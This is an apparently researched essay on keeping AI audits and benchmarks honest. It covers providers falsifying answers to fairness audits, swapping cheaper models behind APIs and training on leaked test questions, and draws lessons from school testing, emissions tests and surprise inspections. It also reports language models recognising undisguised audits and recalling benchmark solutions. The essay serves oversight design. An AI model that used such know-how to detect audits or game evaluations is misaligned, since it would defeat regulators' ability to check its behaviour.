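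The HateDay result is so low because the gap is only 0.008 and the smaller group makes up 8 per cent of the candidate set. A provider can remove the whole gap by altering just 26 of 36,450 answers. Godinot and colleagues recommend candidate sets with enough people from each group, and audit sets that avoid severe imbalance. If both groups were the same size, the provider would have to alter 0.4 per cent of the answers to remove the same gap, and a regulator using 50 canaries would catch it about 15 per cent of the time. That detection rate is still poor, though a regulator may not mind much about missing a gap of less than one percentage point.

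Because both sides know the candidate set, the provider can falsify its answers to the whole set and leave its real service unchanged. If the set doesn't resemble the model's actual users, even honest answers may be weak evidence of how the model treats them. The provider may also have a say in choosing the set, and could object during negotiations to the questions on which its model does worst.

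The provider can also answer every question honestly and change the model afterwards. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how much unfairness this allows if the new model must repeat the old one's answers to the audited questions. Suppose a model approves half the loan applicants in each of two groups of 500. To create the largest gap in approval rates, the provider would approve the 250 people rejected in one group and reject the 250 approved in the other. If the auditor checks 400 of those 500 people, the best possible choice, the provider can still reverse the other 100 decisions and widen the gap from zero to 100/500, or 0.2.

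This is a worst case, since it assumes a provider that can build any model and cares only about being unfair. In Verma and colleagues' experiments with ordinary models, the gap grew by less than the formula allows. But large models come closer to the worst case than small ones. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no way of choosing questions protects the auditor better than picking them at random.

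Hiding the audit set should help more against later changes than it does with canaries. A provider that knows the 400 audited applicants can keep their results fixed and change everyone else's. If it doesn't know which answers the auditor fetched, it has to preserve its answers to the entire candidate set or risk a mismatch when she later repeats some of her questions on the public service. A larger candidate set therefore constrains the provider more here, as long as the auditor goes back to check.

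### Comparing the audit interface with the public one

All these methods rely in some way on knowing how the model treats ordinary users. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, centres the audit on comparing that treatment with the answers the provider gives regulators. Providers often give those answers through a dedicated audit interface, which they build and control. The auditor sends her questions there, then collects a smaller number of results from the public website or app and checks whether the two agree. The paper mentions that during the 2024 European elections, researchers found discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and what the app's users could see.

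A single discrepancy between the two sources is enough to show manipulation if both record the same things in the same way, but usually they don't. An audit interface for hiring software might have a field for the applicant's sex, while the public page accepts only a CV. The auditor then has to guess the sex from the first name. In the paper's experiment, a simple rule based on the name's last letter was right 94.2 per cent of the time, so even an honest provider would produce some mismatches.

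The auditor therefore has to decide how many mismatches justify accusing the provider. In 127 comparisons, a rule with a 5.8 per cent error rate should produce about seven mismatches by accident. If the auditor accepts the usual 5 per cent risk of accusing an honest provider, the threshold is more than 12 mismatches. If the provider has altered 32 per cent of the relevant answers, the paper's formula predicts about 43.

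Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tried this on census data, with a model that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000. The model gave women a favourable result 0.24 times as often as men, far below the American hiring guideline of 0.8. When the simulated provider altered 32 per cent of the relevant answers, it passed the fairness test on the audit interface. The auditor used 127 of her 750 queries for the comparison and detected the manipulation 70 per cent of the time. The formula implies that she would almost always succeed with these numbers, so the reported rate is probably best taken as a rough guide.

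The comparison works only if the auditor estimates the error rate of her guessing rule from independent sources, such as a census. A provider that supplied the estimate could claim that the rule is wrong 34 per cent of the time, which would make 43 mismatches look normal. The provider must also be unable to recognise the auditor on the public site. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest that auditors change their network addresses and behave like ordinary users. The researchers also want laws to guarantee auditors access to public interfaces, because the European rules concentrate on the dedicated ones.

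Much the same method exposed Volkswagen, when West Virginia engineers tested its cars on the road as well as on rollers. It would not have exposed Meta in Japan, where the company removed the advertisements that regulators were likely to find, including from its public platforms.

### From yes-or-no decisions to language models

A language model can also make yes-or-no decisions, and much of the same arithmetic then applies. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the same gap in approval rates to assess language models that make decisions affecting individuals, such as whether to approve a loan. In its method, several auditors pool their results, which gives a dishonest provider another way to cheat, because one colluding auditor can submit invented figures.

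The wording of the questions affects language models more than it does a simple lending model. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, changing only the applicant's name. The order of candidates in a request had as large an effect as any demographic effect they measured. The models also recognised an undisguised audit nearly every time. Private information retrieval can't prevent this, because it hides which questions in a larger set count towards the audit, and every question in that set may look like part of an audit.

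Open-ended answers cause a further problem because the formulas for altered answers need a limit on how far one answer can move the result. A regulator can set this limit by grading each answer, say from 0 to 10, and averaging the grades. But in many safety tests, a single answer matters on its own, such as one that gives working instructions for a weapon. A provider that sees the whole candidate set can search its model's stored answers for dangerous ones and replace them before it commits to anything. If only three are dangerous, it only has to alter three, and canaries will hardly ever catch that.

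Canaries also work less well because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Two honest answers to the same question may differ, so a mismatch doesn't prove cheating. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) avoids this problem by repeatedly asking for a choice from a short list, such as a letter or a colour, and comparing how often each choice comes up at a trusted source and at the suspected service. This can reveal that a company is serving a different model from the one it advertises, such as a smaller, cheaper one.

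Such substitutions may be common. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which a third of the tested services offering Meta's Llama models departed from the published version. Some of these services may have been honest. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that an honest company may run the right model with different settings from the auditor's, and it requires a test to flag each honest service no more than 10 per cent of the time. The paper also considers a company that swaps the model for only a small share of requests, which saves money and is harder to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that if the test questions look unusual, a dishonest company can send only those to the genuine model.

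These tests need a trustworthy copy of the model to compare with. Anyone can download Llama, but the makers of many leading models don't release them. For such models, *AgentProv* (2026) uses the maker's official service as the reference, which makes sense for checking a reseller but not the maker. To audit the maker, a regulator would have to compare the maker's audit interface with its public service, while keeping the public queries indistinguishable from ordinary use.

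Secure hardware could hide the questions without a candidate set. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner can't read and that can certify which program it ran. *TRUCE* (2024) proposed putting an encrypted model and encrypted test questions there, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. *Attestable Audits* (2025) built a prototype that runs standard tests on Llama 3.1 and publishes a certified result, and users can check that they are dealing with the audited model. This would prevent a provider from altering answers or substituting another model after the audit, provided that everyone trusts the hardware's manufacturer. Secure hardware would also keep the questions usable for a later audit, whereas under Godinot and colleagues' protocol the provider keeps the whole candidate set and can train its next model on it.

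## Changing the test often

Every audit makes the test a little easier to game. A provider that ran the auditor's questions on its own computers can keep copies, and even a provider that sees only its score learns whether its latest changes helped. A regulator can counter this by replacing the questions, but good questions take a long time to write and many new ones turn out to be faulty.

### How fast an item bank wears out

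Many examiners keep an item bank, a large stock of possible questions from which each test draws some. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 questions about whether a model gives dangerous medical advice. For each audit it draws 100 at random, then puts them back. Any one question has a 90 per cent chance of escaping each draw, so after t audits the provider has seen a share

1 − 0.9<sup>t</sup>

of the bank. The table shows what this does to the results if the model answers 60 per cent of new questions acceptably, and 95 per cent of those the provider has trained it on.

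| Audits so far | Share of the bank seen | Expected score in the next audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% |
| 5 | 41% | 74% |
| 10 | 65% | 83% |
| 20 | 88% | 91% |

If the pass mark is 80 per cent, the provider can expect to pass from the tenth audit onwards with a model that is no better on unseen questions. Sharing questions exposes the bank sooner. If five providers each face a separate draw and then share their questions, they will have seen 41 per cent of the bank after one round.

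The regulator can slow this down by replacing some of the seen questions with new ones after each audit. If a share s of the bank is known when an audit begins, the audit exposes 100(1 − s) further questions. The known share stops growing when the regulator replaces that many each time. The regulator has to write 90 new questions per audit to hold the known share at 10 per cent, or 50 to hold it at 50 per cent.

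The size of the bank affects how long the known share takes to reach these figures, but not the figures themselves. With a bank of 10,000 questions, the known share would stay below 10 per cent for ten audits without any replacements, but the regulator would have to write all 10,000 in advance. Starting with 1,000 and replacing 90 at a time would give a similar result over ten audits with about 1,700 questions in total.

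### What a score gives away

Even if a regulator keeps the correct answers secret and tells the firm only its score, the firm may be able to work out the answers from its scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how this can be done in competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants receive the test questions without the answers, submit lists of answers, and see each list's score on a public ranking.

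Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and an entrant who knows nothing about the subject submits lists of random answers. Each list scores close to 50 per cent, and some score slightly higher by luck. The entrant keeps the lists that scored above 50 per cent and answers each question as most of them did. This majority vote adds up their small advantages. By the usual approximation, 400 random lists would give a combined score of about 57 per cent, and 1,000 would give about 61 per cent. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack, the final list did no better than chance on 8,000 further questions that hadn't counted towards the ranking.

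Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows an entrant a new score only if it beats that entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The attack gains very little because most random lists reveal nothing new. In their analysis, the possible error under Kaggle's method grows with the square root of the number of submissions, but under the Ladder it grows only with a power of that number's logarithm.

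*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) treats the problem more generally. In its main method, a firm has practice data and the examiner has a hidden set of the same kind. If a result on the practice data roughly matches the hidden set, the examiner confirms only that it matches, and otherwise returns a deliberately imprecise figure. The number of results the examiner can check grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, but only while the number of mismatches stays within a limit. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) puts that limit at roughly the square of the hidden set's size.

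Dwork and colleagues also give a counting argument for keeping feedback short. If a test has 4,000 randomly chosen questions and a model's maker knows nothing about them, a standard bound shows that the chance of the score being more than five percentage points from the model's true level is at most about four in a billion. After 20 pass-or-fail verdicts, the maker could have received any of about a million sequences of verdicts and built a different model in response to each. The chance that the next score is off by more than five points is therefore at most about a million times larger, or about 0.4 per cent. An exact score can take 4,001 values, so there are about 64 billion possible sequences of three exact scores, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

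These are worst cases. Blum and Hardt also rescored 1,785 valid entries from 200 teams in a real Kaggle competition. They found little sign that anyone had fitted their answers to the hidden set, and the Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten. They suggest that people who use a score only to check whether they have clearly improved are in effect already following the Ladder's rule.

These methods help a regulator less than they help a competition organiser. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the Ladder needs a hidden set that grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, so a company could weaken it by submitting models under several names. Brief feedback also makes it harder for a firm to appeal against a mistake. Finally, the Ladder protects hidden answers, but an AI provider that has read a question can often write the right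 answer itself, especially if that answer is to refuse.

### A school district that switched tests

The item-bank calculation assumes that seeing a question helps only with that question. If practice helps with every question of the same kind, new questions won't reveal the effect of practice.

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991), Koretz, Linn and colleagues studied third-grade pupils in a large, poor, unnamed American school district. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and a different one from 1987, and published each school's results. Scores are in school years and months, so 3.7 is the level of an average American pupil seven months into third grade. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 on the old test in 1986 and 3.7 on the new test a year later. By 1990, the median on the new test had risen to 4.3.

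Part of the fall came from harder norms, since the new test compared pupils with a more recent national sample. In 1990, Koretz and colleagues gave the old test again to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The median school scored 3.83 in mathematics, about four months below its level in 1986. On comparable norms, pupils did about six months better on the new test, which their schools were preparing them for, than on the old one. The reading results were less consistent. Scores fell by eight months at the changeover and hardly recovered, so by 1990 there was little difference between the two tests for the median school.

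The researchers also gave some pupils a parallel form of the current test, with different questions built to the same design, and the scores came within one month of the official ones. Other pupils took a test the researchers had written to cover the same content in other formats, including open-ended questions. After the researchers adjusted for its difficulty using results from two other districts, these pupils scored seven months lower in mathematics than on the official test. A regulator that replaced each question with a similar one would therefore have found nothing wrong in this district.

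Phelps, in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, blames lax security for inflated school results. Many American districts at the time bought their tests off the shelf and ran them without outside supervision. Teachers could look at the questions beforehand, and a district could use the same form year after year. Phelps also criticises Koretz and colleagues' study on the grounds that it never got beyond preliminary findings, that nobody can repeat it without knowing the district and the tests, and that two tests by different publishers may cover different topics. Phelps adds that schools may have had good reasons to change what they taught between 1986 and 1990, and that pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count.

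The parallel form answers some of these objections. Like the old test, it didn't count, yet pupils did about as well on it as on the official test, so low effort is an unlikely reason for their poor results on the old one. Leaked questions are also an unlikely reason, because knowing the official questions wouldn't have helped with the parallel ones, although extra practice may have hidden a small effect. Phelps replies that if the stakes made no difference to pupils' effort, perhaps the official test had no real stakes. His point about topics is harder to answer while the tests remain unnamed.

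Phelps's own evidence for changing the questions is weak. He estimated how far each state's scores on commercial tests exceeded the scores predicted from its results in a national survey. The excess averaged 9.3 percentage points in states that rotated their questions and 10.0 in states that didn't. In his regression on 20 states, which he admits is crude, neither rotation nor tighter security had a statistically significant effect.

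### Europe's new driving cycle

The European Union replaced its whole fuel-consumption test for new cars, and researchers could compare results from both the old and new tests with ordinary driving. The old test, used until 2017, measured consumption on rollers with a driving schedule that had changed little since the 1990s. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which had commissioned the road tests that exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, compared the official figures with records from drivers and leasing companies. It found that new cars used about 8 per cent more fuel on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and about 39 per cent more in 2017.

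From September 2017 new models had to take a longer and faster test with stricter rules for preparing the car, and a year later nearly all new cars had to. Using reports from German drivers, the council later estimated the gap at about 8 per cent for cars registered in 2018 and 14 per cent for those registered in 2022. The gap grew by about one and a half percentage points a year under the new test, compared with nearly two under the old one.

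The drop in 2018 doesn't show how much changing the test achieves by itself, because the new test also resembles ordinary driving more closely. Manufacturers also had a reason to report high consumption in the first years, because the EU used those figures as a baseline for later targets. Some of the growth after 2018 may have happened because that incentive ended. But the figures are no evidence that a better test stays accurate for long if it is as predictable as the old one.

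### Public and private AI benchmarks

An AI benchmark can become less reliable even if nobody intends to cheat, because a provider that trains a model on text and code from the internet may include the test by accident. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a detailed example. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a fault and has to repair the code, and automatic checks then test the repair. The model doesn't see the checks during the test, but the projects have published them along with the original programmers' repairs.

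OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set. The questioning model could try different approaches over 15 turns. Each of the three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem's wording for some tasks. OpenAI had already become suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One task required a setting that was not in its description, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning which software version had introduced that setting.

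In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it isn't a neutral judge, but its evidence counted against its own model too.

Keeping the questions unpublished prevents this kind of accident. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, ranging from undergraduate to research level. OpenAI funds the project and has had access to many of the problems, so Epoch withholds some from OpenAI too. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests models on visual puzzles, divides its puzzles by who will see them. The 2025 version of its test has 120 public puzzles for practice and another 120 for testing commercial models.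 The foundation calls the second set semi-private because the puzzles pass through the companies' computers. It reserves a third set of 120 for a competition in which entrants' programs run without internet access.

Another way to stop answers leaking is to ask questions that nobody has answered. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* consists of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, and a computer can check any proof a model offers. But such a test loses a question whenever someone publishes a solution, since later models may be trained on it. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which solved many of the 68 problems at once.

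### New questions are often wrong

After dropping SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best models' results on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of those tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. Some tasks have checks that reject correct repairs because they require details missing from the description, while others have checks loose enough to pass an incomplete repair.

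These figures also cast doubt on the high scores. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes only the sound tasks can score at most 70 per cent. A model that scores 80.3 per cent must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It may have benefited from loose checks, guessed the missing details or seen the answers before.

The older benchmark had the same weakness. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that a model often failed, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). At least 16 per cent of the whole set is therefore seriously faulty. Three experts had approved each task before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

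Private questions written by specialists can be just as unreliable. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems. A month later it released a new version that corrected errors in 42 per cent of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The benchmark now has 338 problems.

A regulator has to allow for such errors when planning how many questions to replace. If 30 per cent of new questions are faulty, it must write about 129 to get 90 good ones, and pay people to find the 39 faulty ones. Frequent changes also increase the share of untried questions in each audit. Massachusetts dealt with this in its school exams by including trial questions that didn't count. Doing the same in an AI audit would show the provider the questions before their first real use, unless the regulator tried them on other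 companies' models or on models it runs itself.

### Comparing results and giving firms time

Changing the questions makes it hard to tell whether a firm has improved or the test has become easier. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the corrected FrontierMath produced similar rankings but higher scores across the board. If a safety test changed in the same way, a regulator that only wants to know which model is safest could carry on as before, but one with a fixed pass mark would approve more models even though none had changed.

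The usual way to put an old and a new test on one scale is to repeat some of the old questions in the new test. In an audit, however, those are the questions that firms are most likely to know. If a provider has trained on them, it will do well on them and the new questions will look harder than they are. A regulator that then adjusts for the difference will give the provider extra credit for having learnt the old questions. It is safer to run both complete tests once on models whose makers have seen neither. This is fairly easy for AI because old models stay exactly as they were, whereas the school district's third-graders from 1986 had grown older and couldn't be retested as third-graders.

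Firms may also need advance notice of a new test. The United Nations forum that writes international vehicle rules adopted Europe's new emissions test in March 2014, three and a half years before the EU began to require it. Manufacturers needed some of that time because the new test changed the figures on which their taxes and emission limits depended. American regulators usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before they can enforce it, and a benchmark can become obsolete in the meantime.

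Most of this delay applies to the standard, because firms need notice of their duties but not of the questions an auditor will use to check them. A regulator can therefore put the standard, the scoring method and the procedure for choosing questions through full rulemaking, and then replace the questions without repeating it. The Federal Reserve similarly uses a new recession scenario in each annual stress test, although it now asks for comments on the scenario first.

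### Publishing the whole bank

In *Why Not Have Open Tests?*, published in Education Next, the economist Eric Hanushek proposes publishing all the test questions instead of replacing them. A bank of 1,500 questions would cover the whole of fourth-grade mathematics, from basic to advanced. Each pupil would answer a random selection on a computer, which would choose harder or easier questions depending on the answers so far. Teachers could freely teach to the test, because a pupil who can answer all 1,500 questions knows fourth-grade mathematics.

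Hanushek takes the American written test for private pilots as his model. Commercial books print its questions and answers, but he thinks that learning the concepts is easier than memorising the answers, which are easy to confuse. An open question bank also saves the cost of continually replacing questions, leaves nothing for a dishonest teacher to leak, and lets the public find faulty questions. It extends Lazear's announced pool of requirements to cover the entire standard.

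The proposal works only if memorising the bank is harder than learning the subject. That's plausible for a nine-year-old with 1,500 sums, but not for an AI model, which can reproduce whole passages of computer code from its training data. A provider could easily train it on 1,500 answers. A much larger bank wouldn't necessarily help, because once it is published a provider can prepare every answer in it. Publishing the bank may not get errors corrected quickly either, since the faults in SWE-bench Verified were open to inspection for a year and a half before OpenAI reported them.

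A regulator could get closer to Hanushek's aim by publishing a method for producing questions and using it to generate new ones for each audit. A program can generate millions of arithmetic problems by changing the numbers, and a model that learns to solve them all has learnt arithmetic. It is much harder to write a program that produces every kind of situation in which a model might give dangerous advice. If all the questions come from a few templates, a provider can train its model on those templates.

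### What should set the refresh rate

How often a test should change depends on how quickly firms adapt to it. Most of the school district's recovery in mathematics came between the first and second years of the new test. Car makers take several years to design a car, so a driving cycle can stay useful for longer. A provider can train an AI model on last month's questions in days, so a regulator should assume that each question it sends to the provider's computers works properly only once.

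An auditor can measure how much reuse has weakened a test by mixing questions from earlier audits with new ones of similar difficulty. If the model gets 95 per cent of 50 old questions right and 60 per cent of 50 new ones, luck is very unlikely to explain the difference. To detect a gap of ten points reliably, she would need roughly 180 questions of each kind. Even then, equal results would show only that the provider hasn't trained on particular questions. It may still have trained on the test's design, and she can check for that with an occasional test in a different format, like the one Koretz and colleagues wrote for their pupils.

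A regulator can replace only as many questions as it can soundly write and check between audits. Suppose that number is 50. If it keeps asking 100 questions each time, the provider will eventually know half of them, which in the earlier example raises the score by about 17 points. If it asks only the 50 new ones, the score will typically be off by about seven points in either direction through chance. The shorter test is therefore more accurate here.

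## Unannounced inspections and what trials of them found

Replacing questions before every audit costs money, but a regulator can keep the same checklist for years if firms don't know when an inspector will come. A restaurant owner who knows inspectors check the floor still fails if it is dirty when one walks in. How much surprise helps depends on what firms would have done with a warning, which researchers have tried to measure in restaurants, hospitals and air monitoring.

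### What a warning is worth

Suppose that breaking a rule saves a firm an amount b each month. Inspectors come in any given month with probability p, and if they find the breach, the firm pays a fine F. Like Lazear's drivers, the firm weighs its gain against the average fine, here p × F a month, and obeys the rule if

pF > b.

Now suppose that the inspectors announce their visits. The firm can put things right for the day at a cost r and go back to breaking the rule once they have left. It will do this whenever r is less than F. Since it spends r only in months when inspectors come, the breach now costs it p × r a month, and it will obey all year only if

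pr > b.

With b = 1, p = 0.1, F = 20 and r = 2, breaking the rule saves the firm 1 a month. If inspections are unannounced, the breach costs it 2 a month on average, so it obeys. If the firm gets notice, the breach costs it only 0.2 a month on average, so it breaks the rule and tidies up before each inspection, about once every ten months. The inspectors find nothing wrong in either case.

A larger fine makes no difference to a firm that tidies up before a visit, because it never pays the fine. More frequent visits do help, but a regulator that gives notice needs F/r times as many. With these numbers, unannounced visits deter the breach if the monthly chance of a visit is above 5 per cent, while announced visits deter it only if that chance is above 50 per cent.

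All this applies only to breaches that a firm can fix within the notice period, such as a dirty floor. A firm with a breach it can't fix in time, such as a rotten drain, pays F whether or not it knows the inspection date, so surprise adds little.

A regulator that stops giving notice of inspections should find more breaches at first. If firms then come to expect surprise visits, they should obey the rules more of the time, and inspectors may end up finding no more breaches than before. Counting breaches can therefore show whether firms used to tidy up for visits, but not whether surprise has improved their everyday conduct.

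### Firms that can see an inspection coming

Las Vegas is a good place to test the effect of surprise because many of its restaurants share a building. The local health district inspects every food business at least once a year without notice. Inspectors often visit several restaurants in the same casino, hotel or shopping mall on one trip. The first restaurant has no warning, but the others may hear that an inspector is in the building and start cleaning. Makofske (2020), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, used 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants to compare each restaurant's results when it was inspected first with its results when it was inspected later.

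When inspectors visited a restaurant first, they gave it 21 per cent more demerits, the points that determine the letter grade it must display at its entrance. They also recorded 31 per cent more critical violations, the kind most directly linked to food poisoning, and 15 per cent more major ones. The difference was concentrated in violations that staff can correct quickly. There was no clear difference in the most serious category, hazards that close a restaurant at once. Such hazards are rare, and staff can't fix many of them in a few hours.

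Inspectors chose the order of their visits, so the restaurants they visited first may have been worse to begin with. This was partly true, since the gap in demerits is 46 per cent in a simple comparison of averages but 21 per cent when each restaurant is compared with itself, which removes lasting differences between restaurants. Makofske's further tests suggest that inspectors getting tired doesn't explain the remaining gap. The 21 per cent is probably a low estimate of what surprise can reveal, because the warning was so short and a restaurant with a week's notice could correct much more.

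Some air pollution measurements are announced up to a year in advance. The US Environmental Protection Agency limits fine particles in the air, and counties that exceed the limits face costly restrictions. Many monitoring sites collect particles on filters that staff must fit, remove and send to a laboratory. To save money, the agency lets hundreds of sites measure only one day in six, and it publishes the schedule at the end of the previous year. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to examine air quality on the other five days.

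Around 1,193 such sites, the air contained 1.6 per cent more particles on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. The level was flat across the five unmonitored days and dropped on the sixth. The average gap is small, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends, but it varied widely. It exceeded 7 per cent when a county's readings in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and vanished when they had been far below it. Zou found no gap at sites that measure every day. When a one-day-in-six site shut down, the gap there disappeared because the air got worse on what had been the monitored days.

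Local governments have more reason than factories to cut pollution on monitored days, because they know the previous month's readings and bear part of the penalties. Factories rarely know the readings, and a single factory gains little by cutting its emissions alone. Many local governments issue public warnings on days of bad air, asking people to drive less and use less energy. Zou found that these warnings were 10 per cent more likely to start on a monitored day. This accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings, so it can't be the whole explanation for cleaner air on monitored days, but it is direct evidence that some officials took the monitoring schedule into account.

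The type of local industry also mattered, as the model predicts. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product plants, which typically run at about 60 per cent of capacity and can easily move work to another day. Coal power stations emit more particles, but they run around the clock, and slowing down for a day would be expensive. In the model, r is low for the wood plants and high for the power stations.

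Zou points out two problems with choosing monitoring dates at random. Filters need planned field and laboratory work, and if the agency drew the dates in advance, it would have to tell the local governments, which may be the ones doing the gaming. Measuring more often seems to work better. At sites that measured one day in three, the gap was below 0.3 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou detected a gap at such sites far from any daily monitor. According to agency figures from 1993, a site costs about $21,000 a year if it measures one day in six and $41,000 if it measures daily.

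Continuous measurement works only if someone keeps the monitor on. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

### What inspectors see once they have arrived

An unannounced visit stops staff from preparing beforehand, but they can still behave differently while the inspectors are there. This matters in hospitals, where a visit lasts for days. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most American hospitals, inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months. A hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation.

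Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, studied patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. They compared about 245,000 admissions in inspection weeks with 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after. Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of the others. After adjusting for differences between the patients, they found a gap of 0.12 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). At major teaching hospitals, the death rate was 5.93 per cent for inspection weeks and 6.41 per cent for the surrounding weeks, with an adjusted difference of 0.38 points (0.03 to 0.74).

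If the surveys caused the difference, about 290 fewer patients died in those weeks than would have otherwise. Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effect could be tiny. As a check, Barnett and colleagues assigned random false survey dates to the hospitals in their data 1,000 times. Deaths fell more with the real dates than with 99.5 per cent of the false sets. Hospitals admitted as many patients as usual during survey weeks, and those patients had similar illnesses, so the hospitals don't seem to have turned away the sickest.

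It isn't clear what the staff did differently. Surveyors look at things like hand-washing and the handling of medicines, but infections and other standard measures of patient safety didn't change significantly. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the researchers think doctors and nurses were more alert because people were watching them. Barnett compares this to drivers slowing down when they see a police car.

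Barnett and colleagues found that deaths returned to their earlier level as soon as the survey weeks ended. So the hospitals could give slightly better care with their existing staff and equipment, but a visit every two or three years didn't get them to keep it up. Healthcare Dive reports an estimate that year-round vigilance at large teaching hospitals could mean 3,600 fewer deaths. The Joint Commission told Becker's Hospital Review, for *Patient mortality drops during inspections*, that it agreed hospitals should find out what they do differently in survey weeks and do it all year, which it calls "continuous readiness".

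The fading effect also means that surveyors see better care than patients usually get, even if nobody knew they were coming. They can partly correct for this by examining evidence from before they arrived, such as records of infections and deaths. Staff can't change those earlier results by working harder during the inspection, though they can falsify the records.

### A randomised trial in Danish hospitals

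Unlike these studies, a Danish trial assigned notice at random, and it found no clear difference between announced and unannounced surveys. Denmark's public hospitals had announced surveys every three years, with a shorter visit in between. Doctors complained that the preparations took time from patients, and critics thought surveyors were seeing an "arranged reality". The national accreditation institute therefore paid for the trial to help it decide whether to stop announcing its visits.

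For *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (2017), Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues invited all 30 public hospitals, and 23 took part: 15 general, five psychiatric and three university hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned 12 to unannounced surveys and 11 to announced ones. They had to keep the hospitals from knowing which group they were in, because those expecting a surprise might have prepared for it. Every hospital received a date for a meeting between surveyors and management, which normally follows straight after a survey, so all 23 expected surveyors two days before the meeting (Simonsen, Olesen and colleagues, 2015, *Unannounced or announced periodic hospital surveys*). Surveyors visited the announced group on the expected date and the unannounced group about three months earlier.

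Nine experienced surveyors worked in pairs of a doctor and a nurse and spent two days in each hospital. They checked 113 performance indicators in every department they visited. All but 11 measured whether staff followed the hospital's own guidelines, for example on identifying patients or reacting to test results. Surveyors mostly graded on a four-point scale, but the main analysis counted only whether a hospital had earned the top grade, "consistent implementation".

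| | Unannounced | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 12 | 11 |
| Measurements | 8,519 | 7,683 |
| Top grade | 96.0% | 96.5% |
| Below top grade | 4.0% | 3.5% |

After adjustment, the hospitals with unannounced surveys earned the top grade 0.6 percentage points less often. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2.5 points less often to 1.3 points more often, so the difference could easily be due to chance. There was also no significant difference on the standards most critical to patient safety, where a hospital can lose its full accreditation for a single failure. Ehlers and colleagues concluded that unannounced surveys were no better at finding problems than announced ones.

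An earlier Australian test had suggested otherwise. According to Simonsen and colleagues, assessors gave organisations two days' notice and compared the results with those of each organisation's last survey, which had been announced well in advance. Results were worse on short notice, but the difference was only just statistically significant (P = 0.044), and the organisations may have changed between the two surveys.

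The Danish trial was less sensitive than its designers had planned. They expected 5 per cent of measurements to fall below the top grade in announced surveys and 10 per cent in unannounced ones, and calculated a 98 per cent chance of detecting such a difference. That calculation depends on how similar measurements from the same hospital are. If they are very similar, the 700th measurement tells surveyors little that the first few didn't. The usual correction divides the number of measurements by

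1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number per hospital and ρ, the intra-cluster correlation, is 0 if measurements from one hospital are no more alike than those from different hospitals and 1 if they are identical. The designers assumed a ρ of 0.01, which makes 700 measurements worth about 88 independent ones. The trial found a ρ of 0.11, which makes them worth only nine. Under the designers' other assumptions, the chance of detecting the expected difference falls from 98 to about 27 per cent.

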